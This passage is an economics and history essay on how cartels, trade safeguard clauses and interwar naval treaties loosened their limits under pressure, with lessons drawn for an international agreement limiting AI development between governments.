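In the 1880s, a cartel of American railroads carried grain east from Chicago, and it expected to lose much of the business to ships each spring when the ice on the Great Lakes melted. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, model a cartel that expects a large and permanent fall in demand. Such a cartel cannot sustain full collusion even before the fall, and it may have to lower its official rate as the date approaches. In the railroads' records, the number of weeks until the lakes opened helps explain when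 the cartel lowered its rate. Unlike parties in a real last period, though, the railroads had later seasons to protect, because the ice came back every winter.

### Is an AI race a repeated game?

One can object that none of this applies to AI. A cartel sells to its customers again every year, but a race to a decisive AI system ends when someone wins. The winner has no later round of punishment to fear, and a cheater keeps whatever it learned in secret even if cooperation resumes. On this view, only the threshold year matters, and the theory of repeated games doesn't apply to it.

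The best reply is that the incentive constraint requires only that a cheater has something to lose and that the others have time to respond. Many training runs, chip purchases and inspections would come before any finish, and neither government would know which was the last. An uncertain end lowers the discount factor but leaves it above zero.

In the two-country example, the limit holds in an ordinary year as long as the yearly chance that the contest ends for good is no more than one in six. The countries had a discount factor of 0.8, and the limit requires at least two-thirds. A one-in-ten chance lowers the effective discount factor to 0.72, which is still enough, but a one-in-four chance lowers it to 0.6, which is too low.

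That calculation is probably too generous. It treats the end of the contest as an accident that hits both countries equally, but a country that cheats presumably improves its chance of winning if the contest ends. This increases the gain from cheating, so the agreement can tolerate only a risk smaller than one in six. The reply therefore works reasonably well for the years before the threshold, but at the threshold it depends on whether the other country really would be unable to respond to a leader.

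### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The railroads' cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, is also the main test case for the competing theories. It had three to five members at a time, which set an official rate and gave each railroad a share of the traffic. Cartels were still legal in the United States, and the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* reported on this one every week. Economists therefore have 328 weeks of data on rates and shipments, from January 1880 to April 1886, a period that includes several price wars.

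Robert Porter's 1983 study first had to establish that the price wars were real. He estimated how demand and costs affected the rate, and used the data to sort the weeks into cooperative and noncooperative ones. He classed 246 of the 328 weeks as cooperative, compared with 203 in the press reports. Mariuzzo and Walsh repeated his estimates in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013) and found that the rate was about 87 percent higher in a cooperative week than in a price war with the same demand and costs.

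Economists disagree more about what started the wars. Porter favored the theory he had developed with Edward Green, which they published a year later in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984). In that theory, an unexpected fall in demand can look like cheating and set off a price war of limited length. But according to Rotemberg and Saloner, Porter's own estimates gave no sign that wars followed unexpectedly low demand.

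They argued instead that the wars came in years of high demand, as their theory predicts. Their table, with the harvest restated here relative to 1880, looks like this:

| Year | Index of noncooperation | Rail shipments (million bushels) | Days the lakes were closed, April to December | National grain harvest (1880 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 | 76 |
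| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 | 110 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 | 111 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 | 105 |

The three worst years for cooperation, 1881, 1884 and 1885, had the heaviest rail traffic. The price wars could themselves have increased traffic by lowering rates, so Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at two things the railroads could not influence: how long ice closed the lakes to shipping, and the size of the harvest. The lakes were closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed equally long in 1883 and 1884, but a price war broke out only in 1884, which Rotemberg and Saloner attribute to that year's larger harvest.

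This is suggestive, but seven years is very little data, and the harvest figures don't all fit this explanation. The smallest harvest came in 1881, a year of price war. If a poor harvest explains the peace of 1883, it should have helped keep the peace in 1881 too, unless the ice mattered much more that year.

Rotemberg and Saloner also noticed that the price wars tended to begin in midwinter. They suspect the railroads could tell from the thickness of the ice that the lakes would open late. A railroad that expected a price war had less future profit to protect, so it had a reason to cut its rate at once. Customers who could store grain would wait for the lower rates, which made current business less valuable as well.

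Ellison (1994) returned to the weekly data to test both theories. For Rotemberg and Saloner's, he checked whether the cartel came under pressure when members expected demand to be high now and lower soon. He also tried four measures of unusual market shares that might have made members suspect cheating. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence for either effect. Unexpected changes in demand did seem to start price wars. Ellison himself concluded only that his estimates give "some support" to Green and Porter.

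Mariuzzo and Walsh measured surprises more directly by comparing the futures price of corn in New York with the price buyers later paid. A typical surprise increase (one standard deviation) raised the probability of instability in the following week by about 3 percentage points, and this built up to more than 15 points if the effect persisted. Foreseen changes, such as the approach of the lakes' opening, had no significant effect on breakdowns.

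This fits Green and Porter's mechanism better than Rotemberg and Saloner's, although the trigger was an unexpected rise in the price of grain rather than the unexpectedly weak demand in Green and Porter's model. Mariuzzo and Walsh suggest that the railroads saw a boom in New York, realized they had missed out on it, and could not be sure what the other cartel members had been doing.

Mariuzzo and Walsh report that while the cartel was holding, the railroads charged higher markups when demand was expected to grow soon and lower markups when it was expected to shrink, even at the same current demand. This matches Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction and Lobato and Walsh's finding about the lakes, but conflicts with Ellison's finding of no such effect on rates.

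The members' finances may also have mattered. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads with a cartel of express companies from the same period. The railroads carried large debts, while the express companies were all creditors and their cartel had no breakdowns. Debt could make a firm value immediate cash more, which is equivalent to a lower discount factor in the incentive constraint.

If surprises caused most of the price wars, a rule for foreseen booms would not have prevented them. The railroads could all see the ice and adjust their rates for it, but they needed better information about one another when something unexpected happened.

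### Cement, cars and gasoline

Cement was a standard example of an industry whose cartels collapsed in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner compared how fast cement prices grew relative to other prices with how fast the American economy grew from 1947 to 1981. For each extra percentage point of economic growth, the relative price of cement grew 0.4 to 0.9 points more slowly on average. For example, it rose in the recession year of 1954 and fell in the boom of 1955.

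The pattern fits their theory, but it doesn't show that cement producers were colluding. Rotemberg and Saloner had no measure of demand for cement apart from general economic activity, and they concede that a missing variable such as capacity could affect the result. The pattern could also arise simply because cement producers are slow to change their prices, which would make cement relatively cheaper whenever other prices rise quickly in a boom.

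American car production rose by 45 percent in 1955 and fell by 44 percent in 1956. According to Rotemberg and Saloner, Timothy Bresnahan found that a competitive model fits the prices of 1955, while a collusive model fits those of 1954 and 1956. This looks like the all-or-nothing cartel, which competes in the boom and then goes back to colluding, but the evidence covers only one boom.

Comparisons across industries tend to support the same conclusion. If firms cut their markups in booms, wages should rise relative to the price of the industry's product when employment rises. Rotemberg and Saloner found this pattern in 7 of 10 concentrated industries and 3 of 10 less concentrated ones. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of prices and margins in American industry, also finds that prices move against demand more strongly in industries with high margins. But it finds that these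 industries adjust their prices gradually, so collusion may not explain all of the pattern.

Testing Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction instead requires holding current demand constant and checking whether prices respond to expected demand. Borenstein and Shepard did this for retail gasoline in 1996, and Mariuzzo and Walsh consider the result a match for their own on the railroads. Rosenbaum and Yang, in *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, also find support for the prediction in the American aluminum industry.

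Bernhardt and Rastad, however, list the gasoline study among the evidence that cartels break down in booms. The two readings are compatible, because in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model cooperation is harder to sustain when current demand is high but easier when firms expect high demand in the future. But a finding about expected demand can't show that firms lowered their markups because current demand was high.

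Other evidence favors the old view that price wars happen in recessions. Gallet and Euzent, in *The Business Cycle And Competition In The U.S. Brewing Industry*, find that American brewers competed harder when demand was low or had fallen sharply, and when they expected lower profits. The effect of expected profits fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's model, but the effect of low current demand is the opposite of what Rotemberg and Saloner predict. Bernhardt and Rastad cite a 1998 survey in which most of the 113 experts also thought that price wars were more likely when demand was low.

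Antitrust cases offer a seemingly more direct test, since they show when actual conspiracies took place. Khan and Strathearn (2018), in *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, add an antitrust authority to Haltiwanger and Harrington's model and predict more collusion in booms. Part of their evidence was that five of six conspiracies began while the economy was recovering. Truth on the Market's *Boom, bust, and collusion* (2019) objected to this evidence. Even with random starting dates, there would have been a 55 percent chance of at least five beginning then, because economies spend most of their time growing.

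OPEC is the cartel closest to an agreement between governments, and its record fits poorly with the boom result. According to Bernhardt and Rastad, its two largest production wars came in 1986 and 1997, when demand for oil was extremely low. The timing fits their view that states cheat because they badly need the revenue, but two episodes can't rule out other explanations, such as spare capacity or poor monitoring.

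## Trade agreements that allow tariffs to rise when imports surge

Trade treaties have allowed this kind of loosening for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), commits members to keep their tariffs under agreed ceilings. It also lets a member temporarily exceed a ceiling if a surge of imports is seriously hurting one of its industries. WTO judges can rule that a member broke the rules, but only other members can punish it, by raising their own tariffs.

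Bagwell and Staiger (1988) argued in *A Theory of Managed Trade* that a clause letting tariffs rise when imports surge can keep a trade treaty from collapsing, even though it may look like a concession to domestic lobbies that weakens the treaty. They adapted Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel model, replacing the boom in demand with a surge in trade. The *American Economic Review* published their theory two years later (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990).

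### Why a surge makes a surprise tariff tempting

A country that buys a large share of what foreigners sell can push their price down by taxing imports. Foreign sellers then bear part of the tax, and economists call the country's benefit a terms-of-trade gain. The tariff also hurts the country, because people there buy less of the good than they would at the free-trade price. The gain outweighs the harm if the tariff is moderate, so each government wants to charge one. If two such countries tax each other's goods, both end up worse off than under free trade.

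In Bagwell and Staiger's model, two countries trade one good, and one government taxes imports while the other taxes exports. World output is fixed, but each country's share of it varies at random from year to year, so the amount they would trade without taxes, $V$, varies too. As in the cartel model, both governments see $V$ before they set their taxes, and any cheating starts a permanent tariff war.

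Suppose the agreement allows each country a tax of $\tau$. With the model's straight-line demand curves, the gain from cheating works out as

$$G = \frac{(V - 2\beta\tau)^2}{6\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is how much demand falls when the price rises by one unit. Under free trade $\tau$ is zero, and doubling the volume of trade quadruples the gain. The value of continued cooperation, $\omega$, is again the same every year, so free trade holds up to a cutoff volume $\bar V = \sqrt{6\beta\omega}$. Above the cutoff, the lowest tax that removes the temptation is

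$$\tau = \frac{V - \bar V}{2\beta}$$

With this tax, half of any trade above the cutoff still takes place.

In an invented example, let $\beta$ be 1 and the discount factor 0.64. Under free trade, the countries trade 6 units in an ordinary year and 12 in a surge, which comes one year in four. A country that cheats in a surge gains most from a surprise tariff of 8. Foreign sellers absorb half of the tariff by cutting their price by 4, and imports fall from 12 to 8, so the country collects 4 × 8 = 32 at the sellers' expense. Subtracting the damage of 8 at home leaves a gain of 24. The same calculation for an ordinary year gives a gain of 6.

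| | Gain from cheating | Value of continued cooperation | Agreement holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, free trade | 6 | 14 | yes |
| Surge year, free trade | 24 | 14 | no |
| Surge year, both countries charge a tax of 1.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | yes, barely |

Each country loses about 1.1 from the loosening in a surge year, whereas a tariff war would lose each of them 18 in a surge year and 4.5 in an ordinary one. The cartel with similar arithmetic had to give up almost half of its boom profit. Tariffs are easier to manage because the gain from cheating is proportional to the square of the gap between the agreed tariff and the tariff-war level. The first unit of tax lowers that gain from 24 to 16.7, while each country loses only 0.5. For the same reason, limited cooperation survives here however impatient the governments are, whereas the cartel collapsed entirely below a discount factor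 of 0.5.

A mild loosening backfires when countries use import and export quotas, which Bagwell and Staiger also consider. In the surge year, a cheater would cut trade from 12 units to 8 and keep all the profit from the resulting scarcity. Agreeing on a quota of 10 leaves that option unchanged but makes compliance less attractive, so the gain from cheating rises from 24 to 26. A quota must tighten in one large step to reduce that gain. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a small shared advance made compliance riskier without reducing what a country could gain by racing ahead.

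In the model, an unusual surge also leads to a higher tariff than an equally large surge in a sector where trade always swings widely. The benefits of open trade grow faster than its volume, so big swings raise the average value of the agreement and give governments more to lose by breaking it.

Haltiwanger and Harrington's objection to the cartel model also applies to trade agreements, because an import surge may signal more surges to come, which would make cooperation more valuable. Bagwell and Staiger reply that this reverses their result only if governments are patient, and that real governments have very short horizons.

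### What the safeguard rules allow

*Safeguards*, an overview by Japan's trade ministry (METI), traces the safeguard clause to a 1940s treaty between the United States and Mexico. The clause became Article XIX of GATT, which applies when imports surge "as a result of unforeseen developments". The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, added most of the detail.

A country may use the clause only if imports of a product have increased, in absolute terms or relative to domestic production, and have caused or threatened "serious injury" to the domestic industry that competes with them. The agreement defines serious injury as a significant overall impairment of the industry's position. The government must hold a public investigation covering sales, production, profits, employment and the imports' market share, and it may not attribute damage to imports if something else caused it.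 In an emergency, it can raise tariffs for up to 200 days before finishing the investigation, and it refunds the extra duties if the investigation finds no injury.

A safeguard may last four years, or eight with an extension. If it is to last more than a year, the government must relax it in regular steps. Afterwards it must leave the product alone for as long as the safeguard lasted, and for at least two years. (Very short safeguards have a looser rule.)

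The country is also supposed to compensate the exporters' governments, usually by lowering other trade barriers. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation within 30 days, the exporters' governments may withdraw concessions of equal value. But they have to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

In the model, both countries loosen their restraint together, while in the treaty, only the importing country does. Bagwell and Staiger show that tariffs should still rise with trade if only the importer can tax it, so the model's reasoning still applies. But an AI agreement with a clause like the treaty's would let one country advance while its rival stood still, and few governments would accept other trade or technology concessions as compensation.

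Another difference is that the legal trigger for higher tariffs is harm to an industry, whereas the trigger in the model is the government's temptation to cheat. Bagwell and Staiger consider an alternative motive, in which governments want to protect the incomes of producers who compete with imports. The two triggers then coincide, because a surge that hurts those producers also tempts the government to cheat.

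### The American steel tariffs of 2002 and 2003

In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on a wide range of steel products for three years, exempting Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan. Eight WTO members, including the European Union, Japan, China and Brazil, brought complaints (WTO, *US – Steel Safeguards*). On the day the United States lost the case, Bush's trade office repeated that the tariffs were meant to give the industry "breathing space" to restructure (USTR, 2003).

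A WTO panel ruled against the United States, and the WTO's Appellate Body largely upheld the ruling on 10 November 2003. According to the American Society of International Law's *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*, the judges objected that the United States had not adequately explained how the facts met each condition for a safeguard. They found no fault with American law.

The European Union immediately threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, as Dawn's *US loses WTO appeal on steel tariff* (2003) reported. SteelOrbis' *WTO issues final ruling on steel dispute over US safeguard measures* reported that the duties were expected to start by mid-December. On 4 December, Bush ended the steel tariffs, more than a year early, and said they had achieved their purpose.

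The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation worked, although the tariffs were also achieving little. In September, the US International Trade Commission had found that they helped the steel industry and hurt the wider economy only slightly, according to Scoop's *U.S. Disagrees With WTO On Steel Duties*. The United States still had twenty months of tariffs that broke the rules. The three-year wait protects only a safeguard that follows the rules, but exporters needed most of those twenty months to establish that this one did not. Steel exporters could tolerate that delay, but in an AI agreement, a country that wrongly claimed an exception could cross a capability threshold before any tribunal ruled.

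The legal study *United States Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* argues from this and earlier cases that the legal requirements have become largely incoherent, and that a country whose safeguard is challenged is almost certain to lose. If so, governments cannot use the clause lawfully when they need it, and in practice it only lets them keep a safeguard in place until the ruling.

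### Do tariffs rise when the theory predicts?

In *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, Bown and Crowley (2013) ran the first statistical test of the managed-trade model. They studied American tariff actions against 49 countries in 283 manufacturing industries from 1997 to 2006. Safeguards are rare, so most of the tariffs in their data are antidumping duties, which a country may charge when foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Bown and Crowley treat both as ways for a government to raise tariffs without leaving the agreement.

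They test three predictions. A new tariff should be more likely after imports have grown quickly. It should also be more likely where buyers and foreign sellers respond little to price, because a tariff then takes more from foreign sellers and does less damage at home. And it should be less likely where imports are always volatile.

In a typical case, with one exporting country, one industry and one year, the chance of a new antidumping duty was 0.17 percent. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor changed it:

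| Factor | Chance of a new antidumping duty | Change | Change with safeguards included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent import growth | 0.23% | +35% | +22% |
| Unresponsiveness to price | 0.32% | +88% | +106% |
| Volatility of imports | 0.04% | −76% | −75% |

All three effects have the predicted sign, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. A stricter test uses only the ten largest trading partners and allows for correlated errors within countries and industries. In that test, the effect of import growth remains clear, the effect of price responsiveness is only marginally significant, and the effect of volatility is no longer statistically significant. Steel makes up 1.3 percent of the observations but 27 percent of the antidumping duties. When Bown and Crowley control for steel and chemicals, the effect of price responsiveness falls to 22 percent.

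The main rival explanation is lobbying. A surge of imports hurts domestic firms, which then ask for protection whether or not the government cares about its terms of trade. Bown and Crowley control for this with measures such as an industry's concentration and number of workers. Employment matters about as much as price responsiveness, but the effects that the theory predicts remain.

This is decent evidence that governments use the exceptions roughly when the model predicts they would be tempted to cheat. It can't show that the exceptions prevented a tariff war, because the data include no comparable trade system without them.

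### False claims and the price of an exception

In the managed-trade model, everyone can see an import surge, as they can in practice because import statistics are public. But the pressure a government faces from its own industries is not public, so governments have the same reason to misrepresent it as cartel members have to misrepresent their costs, which only they know.

Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, studied this problem for governments that learn privately how much political pressure they are under. The abstract of a related paper, *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information*, reports that setting a maximum tariff works better than setting an exact one, because a government under little pressure can then choose a lower one. But a low tariff may reveal that a government is too weak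 to retaliate effectively, so the government may set a higher tariff than it wants. A country that stayed well below an AI limit might worry about sending a similar signal.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, propose a penalty for using the exception. In their model, two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each faces domestic pressure that varies unpredictably and that the other cannot observe. Besides cooperating or cheating, a government can openly break the terms for one period, accept a penalty and return to cooperation without retaliation from the other.

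A government keeps to the terms when it would gain less from breaking them than the penalty would take away, so it has no reason to lie about its situation. A government under heavier pressure breaks the terms and pays the penalty. The international body only has to confirm that the government paid, which is much easier than measuring the pressure it was under.

The penalty has to be low enough that a government would rather pay it than leave the agreement for good. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 16 to a government after it pays. With a penalty of 5, it keeps the terms when breaking them would earn it 3, and breaks them and pays when doing so would earn it 20. With a penalty of 18, it would cheat and leave for the same gain of 20. With a penalty of 1, it would use the exception nearly every year. Rosendorff and Milner show that an agreement with a well-chosen penalty does at least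 as well as one without an exception, and that it should be easier to sign because no government is locked into a bad bargain.

The record before the WTO fits Rosendorff and Milner's view that governments use an escape clause less often when the penalty for using it is larger. Governments invoked Article XIX, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which carry no such penalty, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. They also pressed exporters into "voluntary" limits on their sales, which exporters often accepted because scarcity raised their prices. The negotiators of the 1995 agreement responded by banning these limits and reducing the penalty for safeguards through the three years without retaliation. But the penalty was not the only difference, since Rosendorff and Milner note that Article XIX also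 required the strongest proof of injury.

Making a country wait before it can use a safeguard again is another way to make it give something up in return for using one. Suppose a one-year safeguard is worth 10 to a government under severe pressure, which happens one year in four, and 2 in any other year. After using it, the government must wait two years. With a discount factor of 0.8, the government loses about 2.6 by waiting, more than the safeguard is worth in an ordinary year, so it saves the safeguard for a severe one. With a discount factor of 0.5, it loses only 1.6, so it claims severe pressure whenever it can.

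A waiting period therefore fails with impatient governments, and it fails completely if the exception is worth using only once. A country that wants to loosen an AI limit because it is nearing a decisive threshold does not care that it can't ask again for two years. It would have to give up something substantial at the time, in a way the other countries can see, but not so much that it leaves the agreement.

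A country can also easily lower a tariff again, but it cannot unlearn how to build a more capable AI system. This may help explain why arms control treaties rarely contain temporary exceptions, even when they let a party withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner, who observe this pattern, attribute it to leaders facing fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade.

### What recent tariff conflicts have done to the rules

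In March 2018, Donald Trump put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. He relied on a national security law, so the United States did not have to show injury from a surge, set an end date or offer compensation. The European Union called the tariffs safeguards in disguise and retaliated within months, without waiting three years. A WTO panel rejected the security defense in December 2022. The ruling never took effect because the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The United States was blocking the appointment of new judges to that body.

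In April 2025, Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner and justified them by declaring a national emergency over the trade deficit. Other governments have stretched the rules less openly. The European Union's steel safeguard, which began in 2018, was due to reach the eight-year maximum in mid-2026. Several months earlier, the European Commission proposed replacing it with smaller duty-free quotas and a 50 percent tariff on imports above them.

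The safeguard rules remain in force, but a government that can claim a security exception on its own authority has little reason to accept an injury test, a time limit and an obligation to offer compensation. This follows from Rosendorff and Milner's argument, since governments choose the least demanding exception available. AI limits would be especially vulnerable, because almost any advance in AI could count as a matter of national security. Attaching careful conditions to a loosening of those limits would do little good if the agreement also let governments claim a security exception without meeting any.

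## Arms treaties that made room for the weapons their parties wanted

The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, the most powerful weapons of their day. They, too, let a government decide for itself that its security required an exception, but the other parties could then take a similar exception, so nobody could easily use one to get ahead. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made room for a new weapon in another way. Their first nuclear arms agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

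### Limits on ships and guns

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first naval treaty in Washington in 1922. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain and Japan welcomed a break from building battleships but resisted the American proposal of a 5:5:3 ratio for the American, British and Japanese fleets. Two more treaties followed, both signed in London. The limits below come from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, and from *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* and *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, both on NavWeaps.

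| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total battleship tonnage | US and Britain 525,000 each, Japan 315,000, France and Italy 175,000 each | as in 1922, with almost no new ships before 1937 | no limit |
| Largest battleship | 35,000 tons | 35,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Largest battleship gun | 16 inches | 16 inches | 14 inches, or 16 if others refused |
| Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | no limit | US 526,200, Britain 541,700, Japan 367,050 | no limit |
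| Earliest end | December 1936 | December 1936 | December 1942 |

The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers of about that size. The 1930 treaty closed this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not join that part.

Japan walked out of the negotiations for the 1936 treaty, and only the United States, Britain and France signed it. They stopped limiting the total size of each navy and instead limited the size of individual ships and guns. A party could build as many battleships as it liked, but had to announce its program early each year and send the others the details of each ship at least four months before construction began.

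The 1922 treaty had no clause that let a party exceed its limits in peacetime. A government that thought its security had changed could only ask for a conference. The two London treaties added such clauses, which people at the time called escalator clauses.

### An exception that the others could match

Article 21 of the 1930 treaty let a party exceed its limits on smaller warships if it thought its security was threatened by building in a country that had not accepted those limits. It first had to tell the other two parties how much more tonnage it needed and why. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

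Letting rivals match any increase gives a government less reason to make a false claim than the trade safeguards do. Exaggerating the danger doesn't help a navy gain on its rivals, because they build too. Matching also requires no penalty, waiting period or judgment about whether the danger is real. But it protects only the balance between the parties. If more ships are dangerous in themselves, an unjustified claim makes everyone worse off.

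The parties used the clause in 1936, the treaty's last year. In July, Britain announced it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. The United States followed "very reluctantly", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). Japan's proportionate share was about 28,000 tons. Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels* reported that Japan proposed to keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines.

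The clause did not cover the submarines, because Britain had claimed only extra destroyers. The United States objected, and in December Japan prepared to invoke Article 21 on its own account. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, by two State Department officials, records the American reply that Japan was the sole judge of its own security, provided it used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the tonnage limits.

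So three governments followed the procedure, including one that had already announced it was leaving. They had very little to lose by following it, because the ships were old and the tonnage limits applied on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired.

### Why the clauses could not hold Japan

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, and it left the London negotiations in January 1936, according to Cultural Japan's list of exhibits from the Tokyo war crimes trial. It had asked for a "common upper level" (Office of the Historian, *List of Papers* for the 1936 conference), meaning the same maximum for Japan, Britain and the United States.

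An escalator clause cannot provide that. Article 21 was designed to preserve the existing ratio, so the gap in tons grows when everyone expands in proportion. Before Britain's claim, Japan's destroyer limit was 44,500 tons below Britain's. If Japan had taken its full proportional increase in destroyers, the gap would have grown to about 56,400 tons.

Japan's naval leaders no longer believed that cooperation served them better than a race would. When the treaties expired, Admiral Nagano, the navy minister, declared that Japan was free of an unjust restriction, according to Papers Past's *Naval Freedom*. A government with that view places zero or negative value on continued cooperation. Loosening the limits for everyone does not change that, and only a larger share for Japan might have.

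Japan had probably misjudged its position. The treaties limited the United States, which could build far more than Japan could, and some Japanese admirals had defended the ratio for that reason. In a single act in 1940, Congress authorized 1.3 million tons of new warships. But the agreement's survival in 1934 depended on how Japan's government expected to fare in an arms race, and it believed it would do better without limits.

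An AI limit that rises equally for both countries could have the same problem. It would be of no benefit to the country that is behind if that country wants to catch up.

### Larger guns if Japan stayed out

The 1936 treaty lowered the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but the maximum would automatically go back to 16 if any of the five countries that had signed in Washington failed to agree by 1 April 1937. Japan refused on 27 March, and the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, a telegram from later that year, confirms that the 14-inch limit never took effect.

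This condition was easy to check, and nobody disputed the result, but shipyards could not wait for the result before starting work. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain started its first two new battleships in January 1937, and both kept the 14-inch guns chosen to fit the expected limit. The United States started its ships later and gave them 16-inch guns, a change its designers had planned the turrets to allow.

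The country that trusted the stricter limit therefore ended up with the smaller guns. Parties that expect a limit to loosen on a known date have a reason to delay their commitments until then or to prepare for the looser limit. In an AI agreement, a country could prepare by building data centers that the current limit does not allow it to use fully.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Under Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, if a non-signatory authorized, built or bought a battleship over the limits, each party could also exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to state exactly how far it meant to go. The parties then had three months to try to keep the departures small. After that, each could go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

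In early 1938, the three governments suspected that Japan was building battleships of well over 35,000 tons. They asked for its plans on 5 February, and Japan refused a week later. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, wanted to use the escalator clause. In March, Hull (1938) conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a violation, and relied on Japan's silence instead. Days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he suggested saying that the refusal left the parties no choice but to accept the reports they had received.

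The reports were right. The previous November, Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. Yet naval circles in Tokyo were saying in April that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

If a clause requires proof of a rival's secret program, the parties will probably invoke it too late or, as they did here, stretch its meaning. They could have avoided this by making a refusal to share information a trigger in its own right. An AI agreement could similarly allow the limit to be loosened when a party refuses an inspection, though an ordinary dispute over access could then loosen it too.

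At first the United States wanted no new limit on ships or guns, and Hull warned that it might act alone if the talks dragged on. The British answered that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the French feared other continental European powers would start building larger ships without a limit. In May, Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons and said he could go no lower. He also agreed to keep the 16-inch maximum for guns.

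The three countries signed the new limit on 30 June. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told the House of Commons that it was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest on which the parties could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a matching agreement with Britain the same day. The Soviet Union did so in July (Timaru Herald, *Naval Policy*, 1938), and Italy joined in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

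### Did the clauses keep the remaining parties in step?

The escalator clause preserved the 1936 naval treaty, at least in form. The treaty ran until the end of 1942 and did not allow withdrawal in peacetime, so without the clause the United States would have had to break it to build the ships it wanted. Instead, three months of talks produced a new ceiling that six countries accepted.

The United States, the party that wanted the highest ceiling, chose it. According to a May telegram published by the Office of the Historian, the Americans arrived at 45,000 tons by studying their own needs. They did not know how large Japan's ships were, and they offered Britain a choice between that figure and no limit. Britain's preference for a lower limit counted for little because the United States could accept having no limit at all.

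I would not give the clause much credit for the harmony between Britain and the United States either.

By then Britain and the United States both feared Japan and Germany more than each other. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall 1982) describes a period that began with Anglo-American rivalry and ended under threats from Japan and Germany. Governments arming against a common enemy gain little by cheating each other, so the two might have kept coordinating even without a clause. By contrast, an AI agreement between the United States and China would have to work between the rivals themselves.

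The treaties also had no inspectors. Each navy declared the size of its own ships, and some declarations were false. Germany's *Bismarck* and Italy's *Littorio* were officially 35,000-ton ships, but each displaced more than 40,000. The 1938 increase raised the ceiling above both ships' true displacement, although the other parties did not know about the excess. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the Washington treaty a relevant precedent because it set numerical limits on technology that did not exist yet, and notes that several parties violated it in spirit or outright.

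War broke out in Europe fourteen months after the 45,000-ton limit took effect, and the 1936 treaty let countries at war suspend their obligations. No navy had yet finished a ship that used the extra tonnage, so the limit was never seriously tested.

These procedures were workable because a battleship took three or four years to build. A country could spend three months consulting and still respond before its rival's ship was ready. Under an AI agreement, three months could use up most or all of the time a party has to respond.

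### A freeze on launchers, with warheads left out

The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 was to last five years while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a fuller treaty. According to the text in San Diego State University's *1972 SALT I* (1972), neither country could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July, or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

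The limits on submarine missiles let the United States go from 656 launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring an older launcher for each new one (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Each side checked compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's verification (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022).

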